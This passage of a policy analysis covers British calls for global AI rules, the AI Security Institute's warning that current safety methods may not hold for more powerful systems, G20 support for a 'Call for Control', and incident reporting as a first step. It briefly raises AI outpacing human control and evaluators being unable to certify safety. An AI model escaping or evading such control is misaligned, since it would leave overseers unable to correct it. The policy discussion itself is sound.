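Burnham cited evidence that hackers had used AI to help attack the ministry for work and pensions a week earlier. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. This warning strengthens the case for a compact but also limits what it can achieve, because independent evaluators can find dangerous behaviour but cannot, with today's methods, certify that a much more capable model is safe. The compact would therefore need rules for what a developer should do when test results are inconclusive.

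Five of the G20's 19 member countries signed the Call for Control in September: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Counting the Paris signatories on the Dutch list (France, Japan and Britain) brings the total to eight, still fewer than half. G20 leaders adopt declarations by consensus, so Burnham must either persuade Trump or accept a text weak enough for him to sign. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it contained little.

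Incident reporting looks like the best place to start. It appears in the Call for Control, the Paris Call and Guterres's proposals, and the United States and China have already agreed to set up their own channel. G20 members could name contact points and agree on which incidents require a warning. This would not require a new international institution, so it would avoid part of the American objection. Common testing rules would be harder, because governments would have to agree on what counts as a failed test and what a company must do after one.
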